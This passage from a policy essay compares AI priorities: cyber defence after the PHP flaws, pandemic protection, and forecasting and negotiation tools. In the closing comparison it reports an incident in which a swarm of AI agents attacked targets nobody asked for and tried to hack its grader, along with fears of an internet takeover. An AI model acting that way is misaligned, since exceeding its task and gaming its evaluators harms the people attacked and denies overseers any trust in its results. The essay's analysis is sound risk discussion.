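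When the patches came out on 21 October, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline to update them. Attack attempts increased sharply soon after. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did. That gave defenders about ten weeks to prepare, which is much better than learning of the flaws from an attack. But the number of attempts doesn't show how many succeeded. In December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether the industry had overreacted, though a quick response that prevents an attack can easily look excessive later.

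Many websites could not benefit from the early discovery because the patches covered only PHP 8.2 and later. A scan found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, including at least 758,000 on versions that no longer receive updates. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get a patch. Finding the flaws another ten weeks earlier would have done little for unmaintained servers.

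### More flaws, but more danger?

The PHP flaws were unusually serious, but the number of known flaws has grown across software generally. In June, major software organisations disclosed over 3.5 times as many high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities as in any month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’* that the year's total of published vulnerabilities passed 100,000 in November, more than double the total for 2025.

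The rise in discovered flaws is partly good news, since defenders have to know about a flaw before they can repair it. The records don't show which discoveries involved AI, and people may also be searching harder. The most urgent flaws, which attackers already use or probably soon will, have not increased much, so the danger has probably grown more slowly than the total number of discovered flaws. Nobody has measured how many attacks Glasswing or Trusted Access prevented.

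Defenders have less time than before. VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. CrowdStrike found that 88% of attacks using publicly available demonstration code came within 48 hours of the code's release.

Simply telling everyone to patch faster could cause disruption, because engineers trying to get ahead of attackers may skip the tests meant to catch faulty patches. In November, a bug from a July update took Microsoft 365 down for almost 24 hours, and Apple blamed a faulty update for a separate failure.

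### What a head start needs

The protection that people get from a search for flaws depends on every step after it:

*share of flaws closed for users = share found × share repaired in time × share of users who install the repair*

Suppose a model finds 90% of the flaws, maintainers repair half of those in time, and half of users install the repairs. Users are then safe from 22.5% of the flaws on average. A perfect search would raise this only to 25%. If the model still found 90% of the flaws but maintainers repaired 90% of those in time, the figure would rise to 40.5%.

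A developer that puts cyber defence first should stop adding AI copies to the search for software flaws once maintainers have more reports than they can handle. A growing list of unrepaired flaws would also be valuable to a thief. The copies could instead remove duplicate reports, write patches and test them, which would save maintainers time even if they still had to approve each change. More secure software would also make AI developers' models harder to steal.

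Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to run something like Operation Warp Speed for cyber defence, starting with systems whose failure would hurt people immediately, such as power and water. Engineers would turn frontier models into tools that hospitals and utilities can use, test the tools on simulated systems, and then work alongside the staff who run them. The US health research agency ARPA-H is already spending more than $40 million on tools to find and patch security flaws in hospital systems.

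They argue that companies won't do enough of this on their own. Small utilities and ports are hard to serve because they have little money and unusual equipment. Many survived with poor security because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. Cheap AI attackers would remove that protection, so these organisations may have the most to gain from a defence-first policy, even though they are the least able to use early access.

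A head start is easiest to use when one organisation controls the code, has people ready to repair it and can deliver updates to most users. A browser maker meets these conditions, so a few weeks of early access could prevent a great deal of harm. The same few weeks would achieve much less for a water utility with old equipment and no security staff. The utility would first need people to replace the oldest systems, strengthen logins and keep records that reveal intruders. These measures would help even against flaws nobody has found.

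## Should protection against pandemics come first?

AI might help design a vaccine in days, but people still have to test, manufacture and deliver it. The main argument for putting protection against pandemics first is that those steps take so long.

### The argument from lead times

To have a defence ready when a threat arrives, people must start by:

*latest start = date of the threat − physical work − (mental work ÷ AI's speed)*

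Suppose a city needs three months to plan cleaner air systems for its schools and 24 months to install them. AI that makes the planning ten times as fast cuts the total from 27 months to a little over 24. If a dangerous pathogen appears in 18 months, the installation will be unfinished even if planning takes no time.

During an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2026, the first volunteers received experimental vaccines 80 days after the first reported case, even though the response was fast. There was no approved vaccine for Bundibugyo virus, which caused the outbreak. *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) describes the response from inside the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines. An international emergency was declared 12 days after the first reports, compared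 with 138 days in the West African epidemic of 2014–16, and CEPI issued its first vaccine contracts within two weeks.

Those early trials mainly tested safety. A trial to test whether vaccines prevent the disease began in October with a vaccine for a related virus. The first vaccine designed for Bundibugyo joined the trial on 30 November, almost seven months after the first reports. By then the country had confirmed over 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). The count was about 7,200 cases in mid-September, so it rose by roughly 1,900 during each further month of waiting.

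Other defences take years. Intercept, a $500 million philanthropic fund, wants to develop drugs or vaccines that protect against many respiratory viruses at once. In *Ending respiratory infections*, the fund expects mid-stage trial data on the most advanced candidates in three to four years. Better candidates will probably need more than five to seven years to reach the market.

IFP uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first signs of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. If an early version of a frontier model showed such signs, governments could stockpile protective equipment and start monitoring wastewater for new pathogens. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that the best downloadable models are eight months behind the best models overall, which gives a rough idea of how long the buffer might last. Eight months may be enough to fill a warehouse with respirators,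 but not to develop Intercept's drugs or refit a country's schools. Work on the slowest defences therefore has to begin before any model shows signs of a dangerous capability.

### From DNA orders to vaccines

Screening DNA orders is the defence that most resembles software. Companies that make DNA to order can check each request and refuse dangerous ones. Fourth Eon Biosecurity is developing AI screening based on what the ordered DNA would do, so that it can also assess new designs. AI can do much of this work, but governments still have to get every supplier to screen orders and verify customers.

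AI can also help people notice an outbreak sooner. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as wastewater, without looking for one particular germ. AI can search the results for anything unusual and combine them with hospital records. If infections double every five days, finding an outbreak 15 days earlier means finding it at an eighth of the size. But someone must already be collecting samples in the right place, and officials must be willing to act on an uncertain signal. CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026) describes three projects that turn data from the Ebola outbreak into forecasts for the people directing the response. The projects received $3.9 million in funding, which is little compared with the cost of developing a vaccine.

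Once health workers know what they are looking for, they need diagnostic tests. AI can help design a test and interpret its results, but laboratories still have to check the test on real samples, and factories have to make enough tests for the clinics.

For vaccines and drugs, AI may help more by choosing better candidates than by speeding up trials. In clinical trials, 90% of drug candidates fail (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026). CEPI is backing five vaccines designed for Bundibugyo. If each had an independent 10% chance of success, there would be a 41% chance that at least one worked. Doubling each candidate's chance to 20% would raise this to 67% without shortening any trial. Avoiding failures also saves money, since taking one of the five through laboratory work and a first human trial costs up to $16.5 million (CEPI, *African Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate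 to be advanced to clinical trials*, 2026).

As of April 2026, no drug fully discovered or designed by AI had passed phase 3, the large trials that usually precede approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). This is partly because trials take a long time, so it is weak evidence of how good the newest designs are.

### Masks and clean air

Respirators need little new invention. They filter the air a person breathes, whatever airborne pathogen is in it, and they work from the first day of an outbreak if people already have them. AI could help design cheaper ones or plan their distribution, but most of the work is buying and storing them. In its *Request for Proposals*, Coefficient Giving asks for cheap protection that can reach many people. It has already funded ProEquip, which works on stockpiling protective equipment for workers who keep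 critical infrastructure running.

Buildings can clean the air for everyone inside. They can use filters or far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that inactivates pathogens without penetrating skin or eyes deeply enough to harm dividing cells. Intercept wants to combine these technologies with its broad drugs because neither is likely to reach enough people alone. Its targets make it possible to estimate the effect. If an infected person would normally infect three others, the number after both measures is:

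*new infections per case = 3 × (1 − share protected by the drug) × (1 − share of spread stopped by clean air)*

An outbreak shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other person on average. If that number starts at 3, a drug that is 90% effective and reaches 60% of people protects 54% of them, which alone lowers the number to about 1.4. Air cleaning that removes 75% of infectious particles in half of the important indoor spaces stops up to 37.5% of the spread, which alone lowers it to about 1.9. Together they lower it to 0.86.

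The margin is small. If the drug were only 75% effective, Intercept's minimum goal, the combined figure would be 1.03 and the outbreak would keep growing slowly. The figure would also stay above 1 with the better drug if half of all infections happened in homes or other places without air cleaning.

AI can do little about cost and demand, the main obstacles to healthy-air systems. Jessica Green, who runs a programme on indoor air at the US health research agency ARPA-H, told Zimmer (2026) that expense is one reason these systems have not spread widely. Intercept's interviews with potential customers found that most people don't see indoor air as an urgent problem between pandemics. Even fire sprinklers, which Intercept uses as a benchmark, are in only about 40% of American commercial buildings.

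### Who is paying for the work?

OpenAI began investing in biodefence companies in late 2025. The Star's *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI led a $15 million funding round for Red Queen Bio, which wants defences to improve at least as fast as AI-assisted threats. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, to selected customers. In May, its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced a programme that sponsors access for developers of defensive tools, including Fourth Eon. OpenAI also gave access to CEPI and to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs and tests possible treatments. The announcement lists partners and plans but no measured results, so it is unclear whether the model saved CEPI any time on the Ebola vaccines.

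Britain followed with the AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic (Cabinet Office, *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, 2026). It will first work on early detection and faster development of vaccines and treatments. The companies will provide their share as computing power, model credits, access and technical support. Up to two thirds of the lab's backing is therefore AI resources, so public money will have to cover most of the physical work unless other donors help.

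Other funders have put more into physical work and data. ARPA-H has committed up to $156 million over five years to buildings that detect pathogens in their air and respond with ventilation or disinfection (ARPA-H's *BREATHE research teams kick off efforts to enhance indoor air quality*). Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation are among Intercept's main donors, and the OpenAI Foundation is also giving more than $125 million for public health datasets. Mahajan and Trefethen argue that AI can make discoveries in parts of mathematics without new data, but that many medical breakthroughs will need new observations as well as better models.

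Governments can also lose capacity that takes time to rebuild. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reports that the US administration is reviving biosecurity work years after slashing the departments responsible for it.

### Could the same work help an attacker?

A model good enough at virology to help with vaccines might also help someone make a virus more dangerous. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic described five cases of people seeking Claude's help to make pathogens or toxins more potent while concealing where they were. IFP thinks parts of biosecurity favour the attacker, because the worst pandemics could spread faster than people can deploy new defences. It therefore wants to keep some capabilities from spreading as well as build protection.

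This objection is strong against some research on particular pathogens, which can produce knowledge that both attackers and defenders can use. It is much weaker against work on defences that don't depend on the pathogen. A cheaper way to install air filters would give an attacker almost no help, so a developer could put thousands of AI copies to work on it without worrying much about who reads the results.

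For the riskier research, developers use differential access, as they do in cyber defence. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 to life scientists who pass its verification programme. The approved uses in OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) exclude dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful. Such limits also slow defenders. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

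Avoiding pathogen-specific research altogether would leave large gaps. Clean air would have done little against Bundibugyo, which spreads mainly through contact with body fluids. Kaelber, a researcher in AI-assisted bioengineering, argues that defence should focus mainly on countering pandemics of known viruses. In Kaelber's view, AI can help people alter existing viruses but cannot invent entirely new ones, and attackers would still need supplies that a model can't provide. If that is right, vaccines and treatments for known viruses would protect against much of the danger. But many vaccines target only one strain and may work less well if the virus changes. Air filters keep working when that happens, which gives researchers time to update the vaccine.

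### How would anyone know that it works?

A country could spend billions on defences against an engineered pandemic and never face one. An observer then couldn't easily tell whether the defences had deterred an attack or nobody had been planning one. The strategy in *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) is based on the idea that a country able to withstand a biological attack can discourage one.

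Broad defences against respiratory pathogens have an advantage here because they are tested every winter against colds and flu. Intercept estimates that respiratory infections cost the world about $600 billion a year in lost productivity outside pandemics. If clean air prevented a tenth of that loss, it would save about $60 billion a year even without a pandemic.

Researchers still have to show that air cleaning prevents infections. It removes pathogens in controlled tests, but Intercept says there is too little evidence from ordinary buildings that people then get sick less often. This is hard to show partly because people catch infections in many places. If 30% of a child's infections come from the classroom, even perfect classroom air can prevent only about 30% of the child's infections, and a small trial might miss an effect smaller than that. One ARPA-H team will test its technology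 in 60 American schools. *How to Improve Indoor Air Quality in K-12 Classrooms* (Casey, 2026) reports that the team has up to $39 million and will evaluate portable air cleaners.

Treatments for a particular rare pathogen are harder to evaluate before an outbreak. Trials can show that they are safe and produce an immune response, but usually not how many infections they prevent. Drills can at least test stockpiles and response plans, and can reveal that a warehouse has the wrong masks or that nobody has authority to release them.

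### Is there enough for AI to do?

Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, point out that the physical infrastructure for defence improves more slowly than computing, while AI's help with laboratory work might keep pace with it. This is a good reason to start building that infrastructure early, but also a reason to doubt that a developer should give pandemic defence most of its AI labour. Once AI has designed ten good vaccine candidates, another thousand designs add little if there are only enough laboratories and volunteers to test five.

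Of the general defences, broad drugs could use the most AI. Intercept needs treatments that work against several virus families without harming healthy people, and the search for them could occupy a great many AI copies. Masks and air cleaning need less invention. AI could compare products, find the buildings where cleaner air would help most, plan trials and draft purchasing rules, but a fairly small share of a developer's chips would probably be enough for this work.

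Governments and donors can start much of the remaining work without new AI models. They can buy respirators, run trials of clean air in schools and pay factories to keep spare capacity. AI developers can contribute money as well as model credits, and can tell health officials early when their unreleased models become better at biology.

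## Should tools for forecasting, reasoning and negotiation come first?

Safety research, cyber defence and pandemic protection deal with dangers people have already identified. Tools for reasoning and negotiation might help people notice other dangers, choose between responses and agree to carry them out. Forethought likes the epistemics-first path because, if the tools work, they improve every later decision, including what AI should work on next. It accepts that humanity might still fail with such tools, but hopes it would at least not fail through avoidable mistakes.

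Epistemic tools help people forecast, check claims, reason and decide. Coordination tools help parties negotiate, make credible commitments or verify agreements. A company that underestimates the danger of its next model needs an epistemic tool. But if a company understands the danger and continues because it expects its rivals to continue, it needs an agreement with them. A better forecast might even make it race harder by revealing how close the rivals are.

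### How a forecasting tool would work

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes a forecasting tool that would be as easy to use as a search engine. Suppose a health minister asks whether AI will make cyberattacks on hospitals much worse next year. The tool turns this into questions with definite answers, such as whether attacks will force at least 20 hospitals to cancel operations by December. For each question, it looks up how often similar events have happened, searches for recent information and estimates a probability. It then explains the results, including how the questions it answered differ from the minister's.

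Developers can train a forecasting system fairly easily because they can eventually compare its forecasts with what happened. Scenario planning tools are harder to test. Forethought imagines one that simulates a situation hundreds of times, with AI playing the main actors, and reports which choices made the most difference. Nobody can fully check a scenario about 2030 until 2030, and a consistent bias in the simulation would affect every run.

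Forethought also wants AI to help with philosophy, so that people avoid subtle but disastrous moral mistakes. This tool would be the hardest to test, because no future event will settle most philosophical questions.

### How a negotiation tool would work

Negotiators often miss deals that would benefit everyone because they have little time or are afraid to reveal what they would accept. *LLMs as trusted mediators* proposes an AI mediator for AI companies that want to explore joint safety measures. Each company would encrypt a description of its confidential position and send it to the mediator, which would look for terms that all of them prefer to no deal. The mediator would run on hardware that hides the messages even from the machine's owner and lets the companies confirm which program is running.

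Suppose one company wants a joint pause of 12 weeks and another wants 8, and the mediator always chooses the shorter of the lengths they report. It announces 8 weeks, and neither company could have done better by lying. The company that wants 12 weeks could only have made the pause shorter, and the other already has the length it wants.

It is harder to keep both companies honest if one has to pay the other for the pause. The company paying gains by understating what the pause is worth to it, and the company being paid gains by overstating what the pause would cost it. If both bluff too much, they lose a deal that would have helped them both. A trusted mediator removes much of the danger of leaks, but the companies would still be tempted to bluff.

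AI could also help after the parties sign a treaty. An AI inspector could read a government's secret records, answer only the questions the treaty allows, then delete its copy. Forethought suggests that governments might admit an inspector they could trust not to leak. But both sides would need very strong evidence that it could neither leak nor be fooled by false records.

### Can AI forecast as well as the best people?

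AI is now roughly level with the best human forecasters on public tournament questions. Metaculus, which runs such tournaments, compares a team of top AI bots with a team of its professional forecasters on the same questions. The bots trailed by an average of 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the gap fell to 0.26 points in the summer, far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

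The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion in July. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions. Several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them on the institute's ForecastBench test, and the best system, Cassi AI's, ranked above them on questions from prediction markets. But the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would compare on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to using an old human baseline this way. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but its criticism is fair. The Metaculus comparison avoids the problem by using new human forecasts.

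Another problem with the market questions is that forecasters see the market's price, which is already a good forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) measured how much forecasters added to the price, using an index on which always answering 50% scores 50. ForecastBench's own basic models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it.

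The comparison with people still holds because the superforecasters saw the price too, but access to the price makes the result less useful for choosing first uses. No market price exists for many of the questions an AI developer faces, such as whether its unreleased model would help someone make a pathogen. About half of the market questions also had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders considered them nearly settled. Forethought warns that past frequencies help least with some of the most important questions.

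### Do better forecasts lead to better decisions?

A forecast improves a decision only if it changes what somebody does. Suppose a ministry can spend £10 million to prevent an outbreak that would cost £100 million. It should pay if the chance of an outbreak is above 10%. If the true chance is 30%, an AI system that corrects the ministry's estimate from 40% to 30% doesn't change the decision, because the ministry should pay either way. If the true chance is 6%, correcting an estimate of 12% stops the ministry from spending £10 million to avoid an expected loss of £6 million.

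The best-known experiment on people who forecast with AI help measured accuracy, as tournaments do. It had 991 participants, and an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made their forecasts 24 to 28% more accurate, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's analyses and other research. This is encouraging because leaders would probably also use AI as advice they can question. But the study did not test whether the participants would then have made better choices.

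de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, argues that a single probability is often more useful to researchers than to decision-makers. People who have to act need to know why something is likely and how each of their options would change its chances. Asking a panel of human experts about every option is often too slow and expensive. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, estimates that AI can do in half an hour the research that would take a person a week. This could be a bigger advantage than a slightly better score, because a minister could compare twenty policies before a meeting instead of two.

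But a forecast of what an option would lead to is harder to check than a forecast of an event. If the minister chooses one of the twenty policies, nobody observes what the other nineteen would have done. AI's good record in forecasting tournaments is therefore only indirect evidence that it gives good advice.

### Fact-checking on X

Fact-checking has had larger trials in everyday use. On the social network X, users can propose a "community note" that adds context to a misleading post. The note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. Since September 2025, X has also let AI systems propose notes, but people still rate them.

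Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes, using 108,169 ratings. Politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher than the human ones. The advantage was smaller among raters closer to either political extreme, especially on the right. But only 13% of the AI notes reached the public, compared with 18% of the human notes. X gave posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, so the AI notes usually arrived later and received fewer ratings.

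X has since given AI a much larger role. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that X's own AI writer produced 52% of the notes that reached the public in June. Of the posts that had a public note, 42% had only AI notes, so many of these posts might otherwise have had no correction. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) examines X's newer Collaborative Notes, in which the AI model Grok writes a draft and people suggest changes.

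These trials mostly measure whether readers find a note helpful, not whether it is accurate. There is some evidence that notes change behaviour. Miller and colleagues cite an earlier study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. This supports the claim that corrections can slow a false story. But reposting is a small decision, and the result is much weaker evidence that a cabinet with an AI fact-checker would govern better.

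### Helping groups agree

Google DeepMind ran the largest test of AI mediation with its "Habermas Machine", which helps groups find common ground on political questions. Participants write their opinions. One AI model drafts several group statements, and another predicts how strongly each participant would endorse each draft. The participants criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

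Google DeepMind ran the study in April and May 2023 with 5,734 UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) adds that the groups were less divided afterwards. The system initially weighted majority and minority opinions proportionally, but gave minorities too much weight after it processed the criticisms.

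A group can agree on a bad policy. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also describes an objection from a critic, Volpe, that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with free discussion, where people may have good reasons to go on disagreeing. In an experiment from October 2026, *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* compares groups whose members first reflect with an AI, follow written instructions or do neither. It then rates how well they justify their views and how much respect they show during the discussion. These ratings are a better measure than agreement alone, but they don't test whether the groups choose well.

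*Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion changes. It therefore explores AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. This would save time, but a representative could misunderstand the person it speaks for without anyone noticing.

The evidence is thinnest for negotiation. Participants in the Habermas Machine study had to find a statement they could endorse, but did not have to give up money, territory or a lead in AI. Their success is a reason to test AI mediators on small commercial disputes, but not to expect governments to accept an arms treaty proposed by an AI.

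### The same skills can mislead

An AI that can find wording acceptable to both sides of an argument could also find wording that makes both sides believe something false. The Habermas Machine chooses statements by predicting which ones people will endorse, and X's note writer chooses notes partly by predicting what raters will like. Human approval protects people only from errors they can recognise. An AI advising one leader in private would lack even the check of raters who disagree with each other.

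Honest systems can still mislead people by guessing. Some forecasting bots have treated an open question as settled and given a nearly certain answer. In a survey of bot makers in autumn 2025, *AI forecasting in 2026* found that 38% of the winners had limited how extreme a forecast could be. Those limits make sense in a tournament, where one confident mistake can wipe out a season's gains. A leader also needs a warning when the system is weak on the kind of question being asked.

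Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes public tests of whether AI systems are honest and unbiased. In a "flip test", the tester asks the same question twice and changes only whose interests are at stake. A model is biased if its answers are more lenient toward its own developer than toward a rival that did the same thing. Such tests would help buyers choose a system. Developers might learn to pass them without fixing the underlying problem, so Forethought suggests changing the methods from time to time.

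Forethought also expects good tools to discourage lying. It imagines a tracker that compares public figures' past claims, predictions and promises with what actually happened. If people know their lies will probably be exposed, fewer will lie, and everyone can trust more of what they hear. But a dishonest politician has a strong reason to discredit the tracker or launch one that is more favorable to them. Whether the tracker still discourages lying depends partly on which tools people already trust when that happens.

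### When everyone asks the same model

Many separate advisers are useful because their mistakes partly cancel out. If everyone asks the same model, the mistakes line up. When a group averages the estimates of *n* equally good forecasters, its typical error, compared with that of a single forecaster, is:

*relative error = √(r + (1 − r) ÷ n)*

Here *r* is the correlation between their errors. Ten forecasters with independent errors have a typical error of 0.32, less than a third of one forecaster's. If the correlation is 0.5, the typical error falls only to 0.74 with ten forecasters and 0.71 with a million.

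The Metaculus results are consistent with this but don't prove it. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points per question, while the ten best bots nearly tied with them. Weak bots probably explain much of the difference, but having many bots did not make up for the weak ones. Successful bot makers often combine models from several developers, and at least one added Grok because its errors were less similar to those of the other models. A government could also combine models from several developers, and keep some human forecasters who write down their views before they see the AI's.

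Markets might not supply the missing independence. One highly ranked anonymous entry on ForecastBench gave forecasts within half a percentage point of the market price 67% of the time. If traders come to rely on such systems, prices will reflect less of the independent judgement that made them useful.

### Who would gain power?

A private negotiation tool would help companies fix prices as well as settle disputes, and it could help plotters organise a coup without having to trust each other. Forethought worries that coordination tools could let a small group gain and keep power at everyone else's expense. Commitment tools could also help extortionists by making their threats more credible, or lock people into bad terms too early. Forecasting tools pose a milder version of the same problem, because if more computing power keeps producing better forecasts, the richest users will have the best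 ones and can use them to outmanoeuvre everyone else.

Forethought's main answer is to distribute the tools widely, so that the public can use them to detect a plot or organise against it. This is a good answer for forecasting and fact-checking, which become more useful to society when many people have them. It is less convincing for confidential negotiation, because the secrecy that lets two governments speak frankly also hides a conspiracy from its victims. Slowing the development of such tools may not help either, since companies have their own reasons to build them. A careful developer could start with open mediation, where everybody affected can see the result, and leave tools for secret deals and automatic enforcement until later.

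If one AI system advised the leaders, negotiated for them and monitored the treaty, anyone who tampered with it could influence all three tasks. The system itself could do the same if it had aims of its own. Using separate systems from different developers would reduce this danger but make the tools more expensive and harder to use.

### Will leaders use the tools in time?

Forecasting tools improve decisions only if decision-makers use them. Forethought expects governments and companies to be the main early users, and points out that a tool's benefit to the organisation as a whole is not enough to get it adopted, because a particular official has to risk their reputation to introduce it. That official may gain little from being right and suffer a lot from one embarrassing forecast. The tool may also threaten colleagues whose influence comes from being the person others consult.

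A good track record would help, but it takes time to build. Suppose a system gives each of 140 unrelated events a 10% chance. If those forecasts are accurate, about 14 events should happen. If 21 happen, that is only borderline evidence that the system underestimates such risks. A national leader faces far fewer than 140 comparable crises in a career. New models also arrive every few months, so a leader may reasonably doubt that the old model's record applies to the new one.

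The organisations that need these tools should therefore start using them before they are good enough to rely on. A ministry could run a forecasting system alongside its usual process for a year, without acting on the results, and publish where each did better. Officials would learn which questions the system handles badly, and the ministry could test each new model on the same kinds of question. In another example, X added AI to its existing notes system and left the final say with users, so nobody had to trust the AI very much at the start.

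None of this early work needs a large share of a developer's chips. The 15 best bot makers in the autumn 2025 survey spent about $1.40 on each question. Forethought estimates that an AI-written note costs 1 to 10 cents, which is trivial if thousands of people read it. Checking everything one person reads would take far more computing power, about 3 million tokens for each hour of reading, but a publisher could check an article once for all its readers. Scenario planning and large negotiations could use much more computing power, but running more simulations will not help leaders decide until they trust the results.

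## How do the candidates compare, and is a strict order needed?

Cyber defence is the most urgent of the four candidates, but pandemic protection takes the longest to build, so ranking by urgency gives a different order from ranking by build time. The order also depends on whether companies would do the work anyway, whether the work would speed up capability research, and how much people would have to trust the AI.

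| | Safety research | Cyber defence | Protection against pandemics | Reasoning and negotiation tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | High before each stronger model | High now | Uncertain, probably rising | High when a big decision is near |
| Lead time | Days for known failures, unknown for the rest | Hours to find a flaw, weeks or months to repair it | Months for masks, years for clean air and new drugs | Weeks to build, a year or more to earn trust |
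| Neglect by markets | Partial, since customers want reliable models but rarely pay to prevent disasters | Low for large companies, high for small utilities and volunteers | High | Low for business tools, high for treaty tools |
| Spillover to capabilities | Possibly large | Small, though attackers gain similar skills | Small | Small for negotiation, larger for research tools |
| Trust needed in the AI | High where no test can expose a bad result | Moderate, since people can test a repair | Low for masks and air, higher for pathogens | Moderate for forecasts, very high for secret talks |

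### What decides the ranking

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that cyber risks were already here, biological risks might soon follow, and serious risks from AI acting on its own might not be far behind. By September he was more worried about the last of these. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he describes an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. He fears that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, that is, between March and September 2027. If he is right, cyber defence and control of AI systems are responses to the same emergency, and there is little point in ranking one above the other.

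Judged by lead time, pandemic protection should come first, but a developer rarely has to choose between it and cyber defence. Both can start at once because cyber defence needs chips and engineers within weeks, whereas pandemic protection mostly needs money, factories and trial volunteers.

Neglect matters because the first work on a problem usually achieves the most. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) estimates that for every $400 invested each year in AI capabilities, about $1 of philanthropic money goes to research on AI safety and security, and almost none of that reaches cyber defence. The estimate leaves out companies' own safety teams and security spending, so it is stronger evidence of neglect by donors than of neglect overall.

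The case for favouring safety research depends most on how much capability research gains from the same AI labour. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* rates ten areas of AI research from 1 to 10 on how easily AI could speed them up. The five capability areas average 6.45 and the five safety areas 5.21, mainly because capability researchers can more easily tell whether something worked. The paper forecasts that most capability research will become ten times as fast before safety research does. If that is right, capability research would pull ahead even with the same amount of AI labour given to both.

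These ratings combine one person's week of work with scores from three chatbots, so small differences mean little. A commenter expects one factor to change in safety's favour once AI can do week-long tasks, because capability researchers may then have to wait a week to test each improvement, while much safety research can still use short tasks. Individual areas also vary a lot around the averages. Alignment theory scores only 4.04, but testing models for dangerous capabilities scores 5.93, above the 5.37 for improving pre-training algorithms. A developer that wants quick results from safety research should probably start with such tests.

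### When should one use wholly precede another?

In a strict order, the second job doesn't start until the first is finished. This makes sense when the second job depends on the first one's result. For example, a developer should check whether its model sabotages code before letting thousands of copies rewrite hospital software. But that check is a small part of safety research, so it doesn't justify delaying the hospital work until the rest of that research is done.

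A strict order also makes sense when the second job would be dangerous without the first. Governments should not let an AI enforce a treaty automatically until they have tested whether someone can fool it. The most serious case is training a much stronger model before anyone can control it.

Most pairs of uses have no such connection. For example, people can choose air filters without a theory of alignment. Forethought recommends working on tools for three steps: identifying the challenges, coordinating on a response and carrying it out. These steps could look like a strict order, but Forethought does not propose finishing the tools for one step before starting on the next.

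### Do tools come first?

Tools for reasoning have a special claim to go first, because they might make all later work more productive. Suppose a developer has *T* months of AI labour and spends the first *m* months building tools. Each of those months raises later productivity by a fraction *a*. The developer's total output is then:

*output = (T − m) × (1 + a × m)*

The first bracket is the time left for direct work, and the second is productivity during that time. With ten months and no tools, output is 10. If each month of tool-building adds 30%, the best plan is to build tools for about 3.3 months, which doubles productivity for the remaining 6.7 months and raises output to 13.3. If each month adds only 5%, the developer should build no tools.

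A short period of tool-building costs the same amount of direct work, but raises productivity by *a* per month for nearly all of the *T* months. Tools first therefore pays only if *a* × *T* is more than 1. When it does, the best time to spend on tools is:

*m = (aT − 1) ÷ 2a*

The best amount of time to spend building tools is always less than half of the time available, however good the tools are. In the 30% example, spending 6.7 months on tools brings output back down to 10, the same as building none. If the deadline were only three months away, *a* × *T* would be 0.9, so the developer should skip the same tools.

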